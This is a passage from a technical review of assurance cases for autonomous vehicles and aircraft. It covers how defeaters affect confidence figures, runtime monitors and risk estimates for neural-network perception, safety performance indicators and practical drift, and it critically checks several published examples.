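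As an illustration, take the simplest rule that behaves this way, in which the share of belief that moves equals the belief in the defeater. The assessor's opinion on G2, the accuracy of the network, is 0.90 belief, 0.02 disbelief and 0.08 uncertainty. The assessor then finds a defeater and believes it at 0.4. The amount that moves is 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36. With a base rate of one half, the results are:

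| Opinion on G2 | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the challenge | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Sceptical challenger | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Refuting challenger | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

The sceptical challenger suits the doubt about the older camera. If the images are worthless, the assessor no longer knows whether the network is accurate, but has no new evidence that it is inaccurate. The refuting challenger suits a report that the network misjudged its position when shadows crossed the line. Using the sceptical challenger for that report would leave an expected probability of 0.76 instead of 0.58, so authors should have to justify which challenger they choose.

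An undercutting defeater belongs on the step between two claims rather than on either claim. In their 2026 argument semantics, Herd and colleagues list defeaters among the ways to justify a step. The opinion on that step then affects everything above it in the argument.

Another drawback of the simplified rule is that a defeater nobody has investigated yet would not change the figure for G2, because the assessor would give it no belief and full uncertainty. Diemert avoids this in his Bayesian network by recommending that software treat an unassessed defeater as certainly true. He also mentions a probability of 0.5 as a less cautious default.

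### Diemert's requirements

Diemert sets out 11 requirements for any quantitative method that includes defeaters. Several concern the direction in which belief may move:

- Adding a credible defeater lowers belief in the claim it challenges.
- Stronger belief in a defeater never raises belief in that claim.
- Stronger evidence against a defeater never raises belief in the defeater.
- Resolving a defeater never lowers belief in the claim.
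- A claim reaches full belief only when every defeater against it is resolved.

Users must also be able to give some defeaters more weight than others, split a defeater into parts and assign a belief to one that remains open. A Baconian count doesn't allow for different weights because it counts every doubt as one. Diemert and Weber's language for expressing confidence in words, Certus, checks every user-written rule against an earlier list of 12 before computing anything.

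The requirements don't specify how much resolving a defeater should increase belief in a claim. Diemert describes three interpretations. Under the eliminative one, resolving doubts adds belief, so a claim could reach full belief without any direct support. Under the deductive one, resolving a defeater only restores the belief it removed, so an unsupported claim returns to complete uncertainty. Under the strict one, any unresolved defeater defeats the claim, however weak the doubt and whatever other support the claim has.

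He tests the requirements by adding defeaters to Hobbs and Lloyd's Bayesian network and applying the network to the cruise control argument. The network multiplies belief in a claim by 1 − w for each true defeater, where w is the defeater's weight. The resulting belief in the top claim is 0.67.

Diemert says he uses the deductive interpretation here, but his numbers are inconsistent with it. The claim that the system can affect the car only through braking or engine torque has no direct support. Its only child is a defeater about unintended electronic pathways, with a belief of 0.20, yet the claim has a belief of 0.80 in the network. On Diemert's scale, 0.5 is complete uncertainty, so an unsupported claim should start at 0.5, and this defeater should lower it to 0.40. The claim about the hardware interlock also has only a defeater beneath it and a belief of 0.80. Starting both claims at 0.5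 would reduce the top claim from 0.67 to 0.48.

The Certus version avoids the error for the pathways claim, rating it "skeptical", just below "uncertain". The network can meet every requirement about direction and still start from the wrong level, so a team using this method should look for claims that have only defeaters under them.

### Should an open defeater block approval?

Bloomfield and Rushby would block approval until the team refutes each defeater or accepts it as a residual doubt. Until then, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to the top one. This is milder than Diemert's strict interpretation, because an unsupported claim may still be true, but it also blocks approval. The Bayesian network and the two challengers would only lower the figure, and the system could still pass if the figure stayed above the threshold.

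Lowering a confidence figure to reflect a doubt can hide how serious the doubt is. Suppose the aircraft always strays at unmarked intersections, and one taxi route in ten crosses one. A figure of 0.9 for staying near the line is then wrong for every individual route. If the threshold is 0.85, the aircraft passes even though it is known to stray at those intersections. Requiring the team to answer the defeater before approval would force it to deal with them.

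Doubts never run out, and Goodenough and his co-authors acknowledge that this disturbs most people new to their method. If every doubt could halt a project, engineers would have a strong reason to keep quiet about the ones they couldn't answer, and the case would lose the candour that makes defeaters useful. Diemert values eliminative argumentation partly because it gives developers permission to voice such concerns. He recalls that doubts raised while his team prepared the case delayed the deployment of at least one high-risk piece of infrastructure.

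The two positions are fairly close, because accepting a residual doubt removes the block. Bloomfield and Rushby also require somebody to examine the doubt and take responsibility for accepting it, whereas a calculation can factor it in without anyone making that decision. For a first approval, this is a strong reason to block by default, because the system isn't yet exposing anyone to danger during the delay.

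Once the system is in service, stopping operation until every new doubt is resolved could ground a fleet over a trivial objection. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* acknowledges that new threats will emerge after deployment and calls for a quick way to investigate them, starting with the most significant. A graded figure can help set that order and can show the effect of a doubt that the team has investigated but cannot settle.

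It is the wrong response to a confirmed counterexample. If the aircraft has strayed at an unmarked intersection, G1 is false under the conditions the case describes, and the owner should repair the system or exclude such intersections from C1.

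## Computing confidence while the system operates

During a mission, software has to estimate whether a claim still holds and act on the answer within a second or two, because nobody can repair the aircraft or revise its assurance case while it is moving. Asaadi and colleagues built such software for the claim that a taxiing aircraft stays within 2 m of the centreline.

### Estimating where the aircraft is

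To infer the aircraft's true distance from the centreline, the software has only the camera image and the neural network's two estimates, which may be wrong. It therefore keeps a probability distribution over that distance and updates it as the aircraft moves.

The model behind this distribution is a dynamic Bayesian network, a Bayesian network that repeats the same variables at every time step and links each step to the next. It has five variables:

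- the true distance from the centreline, in nine ranges, of which seven cover the strip within 2 m and two cover the pavement beyond it on either side
- the neural network's estimate of that distance, in six ranges
- its estimate of the heading error, in three ranges
- the camera image
- the yes-or-no output of a detector of unfamiliar images

The aircraft's last position and the last two estimates help predict its next position, because the controller steers using those estimates. These three variables have 9 × 6 × 3 = 162 combinations. For each combination, the model has a probability for every position range the aircraft could be in a moment later. The researchers set these probabilities using simulated taxi runs.

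The new image then adds evidence about the current position. A set of 280 decision trees, each a series of simple tests on the image, assigns a probability to each of the nine ranges. If a detector flags the image as unlike the training data, the model no longer treats it as a reliable sign of position. Asaadi and colleagues added this detector, which the aircraft's design did not show, because their earlier work had found that unusual images mislead the neural network.

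The assurance measure is the total probability of the seven ranges within 2 m. To forecast it, the software runs the model forward for six steps of 0.33 seconds each, without new images. The distribution should spread out as the forecast goes further ahead, because there are no new images to correct it.

### From a probability to a command

The claim fails once the model's estimated probability of the aircraft being 2 m or more off the line reaches 30%. Software on the aircraft chooses between continuing, slowing down and stopping based on the assurance measure, the aircraft's current state and a simple model of how likely an overrun is.

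Asaadi and colleagues settled on 30% using their industrial partners' engineering judgement, to balance the danger of an overrun against stopping too often. A short calculation shows what the figure implies. Suppose a needless stop costs 1 unit, a missed violation costs L units, and p is the probability of a violation. Stopping is the better choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × 1

At p = 0.3 the two sides are equal when L is about 2.3, so the threshold makes sense if a missed violation is a little over twice as bad as a needless stop. That ratio is defensible for the 2 m line, because the aircraft still has pavement beside it and time to brake. The same threshold would be far too lenient for the edge of the runway. If a missed violation were 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the aircraft should stop at a probability of about 1%.

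The 30% rule can also fail when the model has little relevant data. For combinations unlike anything in the simulation data, the model assigns equal probabilities to all nine ranges, which the researchers consider an advantage because it makes the uncertainty explicit. But only two of the nine ranges lie beyond the limit, so the estimated chance of a violation is 2 ÷ 9, or 22%. That is below 30%, so the rule alone would let the aircraft continue even though the model provides no information about its position. A second rule that slows the aircraft whenever the distribution is very spread out would prevent this.

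*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents another design for guiding an aircraft along the centreline by camera, with the commands "normal", "slow" and "halt". Slowing the aircraft reduces the distance it needs to stop. It also allows time for the neural network's estimate to improve and the monitors' confidence to rise, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops. Cofer lists avoiding such stops as one of the aircraft's safety requirements, along with staying on the pavement.

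His design checks the neural network against other sensors. One monitor uses GPS to calculate the distance from the centreline, another finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and a third uses inertial sensors when neither of the others is available. Software relies on whichever monitor has the highest confidence. To test the design, his team deliberately used a badly trained network, for example one trained only on morning images and then used to steer at 4 p.m. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe, although the slides give no rates for missed violations or false alarms.

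This arrangement seems more robust where GPS is accurate enough, because a shadow on the runway does not affect a GPS signal. The decision trees in the taxiing study use the same image as the neural network, so a dirty lens could cause errors in both unless the detector catches it.

### Results in the simulator

Asaadi and colleagues compared how well their model and the neural network's own estimate classified moments from simulated taxi runs as within the limit or beyond it. Sensitivity is the share of moments within the limit that a method correctly accepts. Specificity is the share of moments beyond the limit that it correctly flags, so it matters more for safety.

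| Network trained on | Test conditions | Network's sensitivity | Network's specificity | Model's sensitivity | Model's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 a.m. | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 a.m. | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 a.m. | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
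| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 a.m. | 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.8 |

In the overcast test at 12:15 p.m., the network's estimate missed almost every violation, while the model missed only 1%. But the model also raised a false alarm in one out of five moments when the aircraft was within the limit.

That is a serious drawback if violations are rare. Suppose the aircraft is beyond the limit in 100 of every 10,000 moments. The model would correctly flag 99 of those violations, but it would also wrongly flag 1,980 of the 9,900 safe moments, so only about one alarm in 21 would be real. The false alarms would probably come in clusters, since successive images look alike, but an aircraft that responded to every alarm would still spend much of its time slowing down or stopping.

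The clear-weather test at 11:45 a.m. is more worrying for safety because the model missed one violation in five even though the weather matched the network's training.

Asaadi and colleagues are "cautiously optimistic" about these results and admit that their validation is not exhaustive. In the simulator, the aircraft taxied at constant speed, under clear or overcast skies, between 7:30 a.m. and 2 p.m., so the tests did not cover rain or darkness. The results also depend on the 30% threshold, and changing it would reduce either false alarms or missed violations while increasing the other. Classifying moments correctly is only part of the task, and the study does not report how often the commands to slow down or stop kept the aircraft from straying.

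### Completing the argument on board

In the taxiing study, only the assurance measure changes during a mission. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method in which software also completes the structured argument. ENTRUST is for systems that change their own settings when conditions change or parts fail.

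Before deployment, engineers check a model of the control software for general faults, such as getting stuck, and verify that it always falls back to a safe state if it cannot find acceptable settings in time. They put this evidence into a GSN argument and leave marked gaps for evidence that depends on the settings in use. The top claim is that the system meets its requirements at all times. It rests on the claims that the current settings meet the requirements and that the software will find new settings if conditions change.

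During operation, the software fills the gaps using probabilistic model checking. This technique calculates the probability or expected value of an outcome from a model of the system's possible states and the rates of moving between them. Simulation only estimates these values from a sample of runs.

One of the two case studies is an underwater vehicle with three sensors that measure the same property of the sea, such as temperature. The vehicle must take at least 20 accurate measurements in every 10 m, and its sensors must use no more than 120 joules over that distance. Among settings that meet both requirements, it should choose the one with the best balance of energy and speed. If it finds none within two seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate, it must stop.

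In one scenario, the vehicle travels at 2.8 m/s with sensors 2 and 3 switched on, each taking four measurements a second. Sensor 3 then drops to one a second. The vehicle covers 10 m in about 3.6 seconds, so the number of measurements over that distance falls from about 29 to 18, of which only 13 would be accurate enough. The software checks 147 settings (seven sensor combinations at each of 21 speeds). It switches sensor 1 on and sensor 3 off, raises the speed to 3.2 m/s, and adds the results to the argument as evidence that the new settings meet the requirements. It stores each version of the case so that auditors can examine it later. In systems with human supervision, an operator could read the new version before approving a major change.

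The other case study is a currency trading system that combines six online services, each available from two providers. This gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The software looks for one that completes at least 90% of transactions successfully and takes no more than five seconds on average. If it finds none within two seconds, the system places no orders.

On a laptop, checking all the settings took less than 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the trading system. The second figure is uncomfortably close to the deadline. Checking time grows exponentially with the size of the system, and Calinescu and colleagues consider the current version suitable for up to hundreds of settings. A vehicle with six sensors would have 63 combinations at 21 speeds, or 1,323 settings. Even at 10 milliseconds each, checking them would take about 13 seconds, and the vehicle would have to stop and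 wait. The researchers suggest reusing recent results and checking likely settings in advance, which shortened the search considerably in their earlier work.

ENTRUST made the right choice in all the reported scenarios, including tests with randomly chosen energy costs for vehicles with three to six sensors. These simulations included sudden sensor failures and recoveries, but the researchers had not tested the method in the real world.

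The software calculates the expected number of accurate measurements, but not how much confidence to place in that number. A setting with an expected value just above 20 counts as meeting the requirement, even though the vehicle would take fewer than 20 accurate measurements on many individual stretches. The calculation also assumes that the model is correct. If a sensor is less accurate at 3.2 m/s than the model assumes, ENTRUST will fill the gap in the argument with a precise result that is wrong for the real vehicle.

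### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

One remedy is to monitor the model's assumptions directly. In their position paper, Ruchkin and colleagues start from a formal proof that a vehicle is safe under certain assumptions, then estimate during the mission how likely it is that those assumptions still hold.

Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof assumes, among other things, that the vehicle responds to commands as modelled and that it neither misses obstacles nor reports false ones. Not every assumption matters all the time. For example, the assumption that the vehicle misses no obstacles is irrelevant once it has detected one, and only then does it matter how accurately it measures the distance to the obstacle. The researchers write these conditions as a logical formula, so that doubt about an assumption lowers the overall confidence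 only when it could affect safety.

As long as the assumptions hold, the proof guarantees safety. If they fail, the vehicle may still be safe by luck or because it has some margin. The probability that the assumptions hold is therefore a lower bound on the probability of safety. This bound is conservative, but it can cause false alarms.

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on two simulated systems. One is an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 m and 50 m from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. The other, a standard exercise, is an underpowered car that must build up enough speed to climb a hill. Each system has two assumptions, each with its own monitor.

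For the underwater vehicle, one monitor keeps many estimates of the vehicle's distance and heading, and gives more weight to those that fit the sensor readings. Its confidence is the share of the weight on estimates for which the proof guarantees safety. The other monitor compares the last four readings with the model of how the vehicle moves. Its confidence falls as it rules out more of the model's possible settings as explanations for those readings. The researchers adjust each monitor's output using test data, so that an assumption given a confidence of 0.8 holds about 80% of the time.

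The researchers tried several ways to combine the two monitors' outputs. With outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, an equally weighted average gives 0.5 and the product gives 0.09, which is much closer to the truth when the proof needs both assumptions. They also proved a limit on the product's error, provided that each monitor's error has a known limit and the assumptions are independent in a certain sense.

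A monitor's score for predicting safety is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen safe moment a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5. For the car, the two monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67 separately and 0.78 when their confidence values were multiplied. For the underwater vehicle, they scored 0.80 and 0.66 separately and 0.82 together, so the weaker monitor added little. A method that learned from joint records of both monitors scored 0.92 for the underwater vehicle, but it requires data that separate development teams may not have.

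When an assumption failed, the car still reached the top in time in 18% of cases, and the underwater vehicle stayed within its limits in 6%. False alarms from harmless violations were therefore fairly uncommon. These rates depend on the faults chosen for the tests, such as a jammed fin that limits how fast the vehicle can turn. A system with wider safety margins would tolerate more violations, so the same monitors would raise more false alarms.

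The researchers also tried to make the monitors more cautious by penalising overconfidence more heavily during adjustment. This worked for the underwater vehicle. For the car, the largest overconfidence of the multiplied figure stayed at about 0.18, because one monitor became more cautious on average but less cautious when its confidence was 90% or higher. Overconfidence matters most in that range, because a high figure allows a system to carry on. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest treating such monitors as an early warning "rather than a final arbiter of safety", which seems right on this evidence.

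### Recomputing the risk of an accident

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues describe a framework, ReSonAte, that estimates the probability of a crash directly. Low confidence in an assumption does not give that probability. The framework uses a bow-tie diagram, which traces the paths from threats to an accident and marks the barriers along them.

Their main example is a simulated self-driving car. The threats are pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles in the car's path. The neural network that drives the car is the barrier that should keep it from approaching them too fast, and automatic emergency braking is the barrier that should prevent a collision if it does. For each type of threat, the software calculates

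rate of unsafe approaches = rate of threats × probability that the network fails

It adds these rates and multiplies the total by the probability that emergency braking fails. Both probabilities change with conditions. In the simulation, rain made the radar noisier, so the probability that emergency braking worked was 0.83 in the lightest rain and 0.06 in the heaviest.

Suppose the car meets two threats a minute and the network handles 60% of them (both figures are invented). That leaves 0.8 unsafe approaches a minute. The collision rate is then 0.8 × 0.17, or about 0.14 collisions a minute, in light rain and 0.8 × 0.94, or about 0.75, in the heaviest rain. The estimated risk rises more than fivefold, even if the rain has no effect on the cameras.

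The researchers estimated the barrier probabilities from simulation. For the network's handling of other vehicles, they ran 300 scenes and considered blur and blockage in each of three cameras, plus a monitor for unfamiliar images. The six yes-or-no camera faults alone make 64 combinations, which leaves an average of fewer than five scenes for each, so they measured the effect of each condition separately and multiplied the effects. This requires much less data, but it could miss cases where two faults are much worse together than their separate effects suggest, such as a blurred camera on one side and a blocked one on the other.

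In 608 validation runs, the car averaged 0.83 collisions a minute. The changing estimates fitted the collisions in individual runs clearly better than a constant rate of 0.83, even though the researchers calculated that constant from the same runs. This is good evidence that the software can separate more dangerous conditions from less dangerous ones.

The estimates were less reliable as absolute figures. Hartsell and colleagues note that estimates above one collision a minute were too high. The software also underestimated the risk in better conditions, which matters more. The line the researchers fitted to the runs with lower estimates implies about 0.5 collisions a minute where the software estimated 0.4.

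The car also crashed almost every minute, which made the barrier probabilities easy to measure. But a production vehicle would fail only in rare combinations of conditions, and the researchers acknowledge that random sampling would seldom produce them. They propose searching for such combinations deliberately.

The risk calculation takes only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs are much slower and raised the time for each cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers more than 3 m in 0.217 seconds, so a designer has to account for the running time of the monitors as well as the calculation.

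If the estimated risk goes above a set limit, ReSonAte can mark the corresponding goal in the assurance case as no longer valid and trigger a response, such as stopping the car. In an example with an underwater vehicle, one thruster lost power and the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. It fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed work among its thrusters. The researchers had not yet checked these figures against many runs.

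### Choosing what to compute

These methods would respond differently to a shadow across the centreline. The taxiing model would widen its distribution over the aircraft's position if the detector flagged the image. Assumption monitors would lower the confidence that the camera's error is within the range covered by the proof. ReSonAte would raise the estimated rate of runway overruns if its designers had measured how shadows affect steering. ENTRUST would respond only if the shadow changed a quantity in its model.

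Ruchkin and colleagues count it as an advantage that their monitors, unlike a bow-tie diagram, do not need a complete list of hazards. The monitors still need a list of assumptions, which can also be incomplete. If a team already has a formal proof, monitoring the proof's assumptions is the natural choice because each monitor corresponds to an assumption in the structured argument. Without a proof, forecasting the property itself is more practical. A risk estimate is the best basis for comparing dangers, such as stopping on an active runway and drifting towards its edge, but it needs the most data about failures.

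### Tests on physical machines

Results from simulation do not show whether the monitors would work with real sensors. Asaadi and colleagues added a display of their assurance measure to the aircraft's system, for use by a safety observer crew, but their reported results come from the simulator.

*Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, by Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center, describes a bench test with a real rover. The rover belongs to a planned fleet that will map unknown terrain. Its position sensor is noisy, so software smooths the readings, but a few large errors can distort the result. Two checks are meant to discard such errors before smoothing, and the safety analysis initially assumed they would catch 99% of them. Monitors on the rover count suspicious readings and send the counts to the ground control system's screens.

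The team left the rover on a table for a minute, moved it around, and then took it off the table and put it back. The counts of impossible jumps in position rose when the position and speed estimates became unreasonable, as intended. This shows the monitors and the link to the ground can work on real hardware. The trial did not test the 99% figure, because the team would need to know how many large errors occurred to work out what share the checks caught. Sljivo and colleagues had not yet connected the ground control system to the assurance case, so somebody still had to compare the counts on the screen with the figure in the case.

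## Revising the case from operating records

In the rover trial, a person still had to work out what the counts on the screen meant for the 99% figure in the safety case. Between missions, there is time to do this properly and to use the records of many runs to check whether the risk has stayed at the approved level.

### Indicators and the claims they test

UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this purpose, as *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* explains. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) says that an SPI's threshold must test a claim in the safety case, because people tend to apply the name to measurements that have little to do with safety. For example, a measurement of how smoothly a robotaxi corners may reflect passenger comfort, but it is an SPI only if a safety claim depends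 on it.

Denney and Pai also specify the exposure, the length of time or number of events that the measurement covers. One of their indicators for the taxiing aircraft is "at most one runway overrun in a million taxi operations". This is a lagging indicator, because it changes only after an accident. It is also slow, and so imprecise that an aircraft with twice the allowed overrun rate would still have a 41% chance of passing.

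A leading indicator should change before anyone gets hurt. One example is how many pedestrians one of a car's sensor channels misses, since another channel may still detect them. Diemert suggests a score for near misses that gives more weight to pedestrians and cyclists than to other vehicles. Over 30 days, a score of zero is acceptable, a score above zero is a warning, and a score above nine signals danger.

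In Denney and Pai's scheme, the claim that overruns are acceptably rare rests on supporting claims that safeguards work as often as the safety case assumes and that triggering events are as rare as it assumes. Each supporting claim can have its own indicator. If an indicator breaches its threshold, an engineer can follow the argument upwards from that claim to see which accident it affects. Diemert considers this an improvement on data dashboards, which often show many figures with no explanation of why they matter.

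Which claim an indicator tracks can matter more than whether it leads or lags. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, an inquiry panel criticised the company for relying on lagging indicators. Hopkins (2009) disagrees, arguing that BP's real problem was tracking injuries that kept people off work, which are poor evidence of whether a refinery has its hazardous processes under control. A leading indicator of minor injuries would have been just as misleading.

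### Practical drift

Practical drift is the unnoticed rise in risk as an operator relaxes one safeguard after another. It usually starts with a reasonable decision, such as letting aircraft stray for longer on a large, dry runway in clear weather. Denney and Pai compare it to keeping up with motorway traffic when everyone is speeding, which isn't always unsafe but is generally riskier, even though nobody is trying to undermine safety.

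Something similar happened before the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak from a chemical plant killed thousands of people. According to Leveson, the plant's operators turned off the refrigeration unit that kept a toxic chemical cool, most likely to save money. They also raised the high-temperature alarm's threshold to match, so it could no longer give an early warning.

Denney and Pai require the measurement to stay the same when the operator relaxes a safeguard, which would prevent this second step. Suppose the approved design switches off the network after the aircraft has been off the line for two seconds, and the operator extends this to four. Switching it off after three seconds still counts as a failure, even though the new limit allows it.

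### The bow-tie diagram

Denney and Pai use a bow-tie diagram, like the one in ReSonAte, to work out how such failures affect the accident risk. The hazard, called the top event, is in the middle. Barriers on the left should keep threats from causing it, and those on the right should keep it from becoming an accident.

The diagram covers an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in low visibility and without a crosswind. The top event is straying too far from the centreline, and the accident is running off the side of the runway. It shows two threats, a controller that wrongly steers away from the line and markings that the camera cannot see. Four barriers should prevent the top event. One of them, perception failover, disengages the neural network when the aircraft has strayed too far or for too long. If these barriers fail, emergency braking is the only one left to prevent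 the accident.

Engineers divide the target level of safety, here one overrun per million taxi operations, among the scenarios, threats and barriers, and it is easy to make mistakes in doing so. If 10% of taxi operations take place in the dusk conditions, Denney and Pai would allow one overrun per 100,000 of those operations. But a million taxi operations would include 100,000 at dusk, so this scenario alone could use up the whole allowance.

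### Relaxing two barriers

Perception failover worked in 24 of 32 development tests, so its prior is Beta(24, 8) and its integrity, the probability that it works when needed, is 0.75. In the example, the operator relaxes the failover and then records four failures in ten taxi operations. Adding the six successes and four failures to the prior gives Beta(30, 12), which lowers the integrity to 0.714.

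Denney and Pai also raise the probability of obscured markings from 0.05 to 0.067, because the markings must have been obscured each time the barrier failed. With both changes, the probability of an overrun rises from 1.60 to 2.39 per 100,000 operations. The risk ratio, the current probability divided by the approved one, is 1.49.

The operator then relaxes emergency braking as well, and its integrity falls to about 0.96.

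| | Approved baseline | Failover relaxed | Braking relaxed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of perception failover | 0.75 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Probability of obscured markings | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Integrity of emergency braking | about 0.996 | about 0.996 | 0.96 |
| Overruns per 100,000 operations | 1.60 | 2.39 | about 24 |
| Risk ratio | 1 | 1.49 | about 15 |

The 0.996 is inferred from the tenfold jump in the last column. A drop from 99.6% to 96% raises the brakes' failure rate tenfold, from 0.4% to 4%.

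Aviation safety teams commonly sort risks into a grid with five levels of probability and five of severity. After the first change, the overrun stays in the same "low" cell, so a team that looked only at the cell would miss a rise of nearly half. After the second, the risk exceeds the target. The baseline of 1.60 per 100,000 also exceeds the target, although Denney and Pai assume otherwise. Their figures are illustrative, and the changes between columns are more informative than the absolute levels.

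The operator might not notice anything wrong for a long time. At 24 overruns per 100,000 operations, there is a 79% chance of completing 1,000 operations without one. A useful leading indicator would have to measure something short of brake failure, such as how late the brakes come on, because braking is the last barrier and every brake failure is an overrun.

### Testing the example

Denney and Pai's method shows how much a weakened barrier adds to the accident risk, which a breached threshold alone cannot show. But several numbers in the example are much less reliable than they look.

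The indicator for perception failover allows at most two failures in ten. Denney and Pai derived this limit by adding one standard deviation to the barrier's average integrity, which gives 0.825, and requiring at least eight successes in ten. An unchanged barrier, with an integrity of 0.75, would exceed the limit about 47% of the time, and one that had weakened to 0.60 would exceed it about 83% of the time, so a breach is only weak evidence of a change. A limit of 32 failures in 100 would distinguish the two much better, because the unchanged barrier would exceed it about 4% of the time and the weakened one about 94%.

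*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* proposes extra monitors that check the SPIs themselves and serve as defeaters in the argument. A sensible check would be each indicator's false-alarm rate.

The percentages above assume that every operation calls on the barrier. But Denney and Pai count taxi operations, and they expect obscured markings in only 5% of them. Ten operations would then call on the barrier only 0.5 times on average, so even a barrier that never worked would break the limit only about 1% of the time. The indicator should count ten demands on the barrier, however many operations that takes.

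**The update.** The new estimate for the barrier treats the ten operations as ten demands, six of which it met. The new estimate for the markings counts only the four failures as occasions when they were obscured. These cannot both be right, since the barrier would also have needed obscured markings to respond to in the six successful cases. Using one count throughout gives different results:

| Demands counted | Barrier integrity | Probability of obscured markings | Probability that markings are obscured and the barrier fails |
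|---|---|---|---|
| Approved baseline | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| Ten for the barrier, four for the markings | 0.714 | 0.067 | 0.019 |
| Four for both | 0.667 | 0.067 | 0.022 |
| Ten for both | 0.714 | 0.095 | 0.027 |

The inconsistent count gives the lowest risk of the three updates. It raises the probability in the last column by a factor of 1.5, compared with 1.8 for four demands and 2.2 for ten.

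Even in the published figures, most of the increase in risk comes from the markings. The barrier's failure probability rises by 14%, from 0.25 to 0.286, while the probability of obscured markings rises by a third. Denney and Pai distinguish practical drift, inside the system, from changes in its surroundings. The risk ratio combines the two, so a team that saw a ratio of 1.49 and restored the original barrier would remove only the smaller part of the increase.

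The 32 development tests were also run before the operator relaxed the barrier. The relaxed version has worked six out of ten times, and those results alone would give an integrity of 0.58 with a flat prior. Averaging them with the older tests hides some of the drift that the calculation is meant to reveal.

Ten operations are too few to show whether the risk has changed. Denney and Pai's software passes only the average values through the model, and they plan to include the uncertainty later. A rough calculation with the full beta distributions, treating the baseline as exact, gives a risk ratio between about 0.7 and 2.8. Denney and Pai also suggest fitting a trend line to a series of risk ratios and using its slope to indicate drift. That would be more convincing than a single ratio, provided each ratio is based on enough new data.

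### A faster response to violations

A Bayesian estimate based on a long record changes slowly, which is a drawback if the system has just started to fail. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* proposes a rule that reacts sooner and tests it on the traffic-cone detector in simulated drives past construction sites.

For each video frame, a monitor calculates the share of cones within a set distance that the detector missed. A share of half or more is a violation. The software groups the frames into windows of ten and turns each window's counts into a subjective opinion. To update the opinion on the claim, it adds the window's evidence by cumulative fusion and then applies the refuting challenger, which moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the window's disbelief.

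Suppose the evidence for the claim is worth 45 good frames and 3 bad ones, which gives a belief of 0.90. A clean window of ten frames raises it to 0.917. A window with one violation has a disbelief of 1 ÷ 12. If belief in the claim is reduced by that fraction, it falls to 0.825, and it takes five clean windows to return to 0.90. A Bayesian update would change much less after the same violation. The expected share of good frames would fall from 0.920 to 0.917, because one bad frame in ten is close to the rate expected from the record.

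The researchers wanted this asymmetry because they regard a violation as a reason for prompt action and a clean window as weak evidence that has to accumulate. In the simulation, belief fell when violations occurred and recovered slowly afterwards. It rose during a drive without violations, but some of the uncertainty remained after a short night drive.

The disadvantage is that the result is no longer a calibrated probability. If a detector always has one bad frame in ten, the Bayesian estimate for good frames after 1,000 frames is 0.90, which is correct. For the same detector and record, and starting from the same 48 frames of evidence, the new rule gives a belief of about 0.09 with windows of 10 frames and about 0.52 with windows of 100.

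This happens because a good frame adds one unit of evidence, but a violation removes a share of all the belief built up so far. The longer the record, the more clean windows it takes to make up for one violation.

A belief of 0.52 therefore cannot be used as a barrier's integrity in a bow-tie diagram, and a safety board cannot convert a threshold of 0.80 into a tolerable number of bad frames. The researchers consider their method complementary to Denney and Pai's, which is reasonable if a team keeps the two figures separate, using the plain counts to estimate risk and the new rule to decide when to investigate. To prevent overreaction, the researchers suggest responding only if a drop in confidence persists for a minimum period.

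A team can also respond quickly while still using probability, by including a sudden fault in the model. Suppose a healthy detector has violations in 8% of frames and a degraded one in 50%, and the assessor starts with a 1% belief that the detector has degraded. One violation in ten frames lowers that belief to about 0.03%, while five raise it to about 82%. The calculation treats frames as independent, but successive frames of real video look alike, so the belief should change less in practice.

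Both approaches need better counting than the published monitor provides. It records a frame with no cones in range as a success, so driving along an empty road would increase belief in the cone detector. This is the same mistake as counting taxi operations instead of demands. The monitor would also never record a violation for a detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame, although the original claim rests on a test in which the actual detector found almost 96%. The monitor takes the cones' true positions from the simulator, so a car on a real road would need another source.

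### Releasing a new version

The owner will eventually change the software in response to the operating records. Ramadan (2023) points out in *A Practical Approach for the automation of product safety case generation* that agile teams then need a complete safety case for every release, instead of just one at the start of production. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) uses the term "continuous recertification" for arrangements in which monitoring triggers new evidence and a new safety evaluation.

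Railway companies have traditionally updated safety-critical software only every few months or years, because reassessment takes so long. In *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023) expect a neural network that detects obstacles to need more frequent updates. Its training data cannot cover every unusual case, the railway's surroundings change, and new laws may require new tests. In the safe.trAIn project, they designed a process for updating such a network on a driverless regional train.

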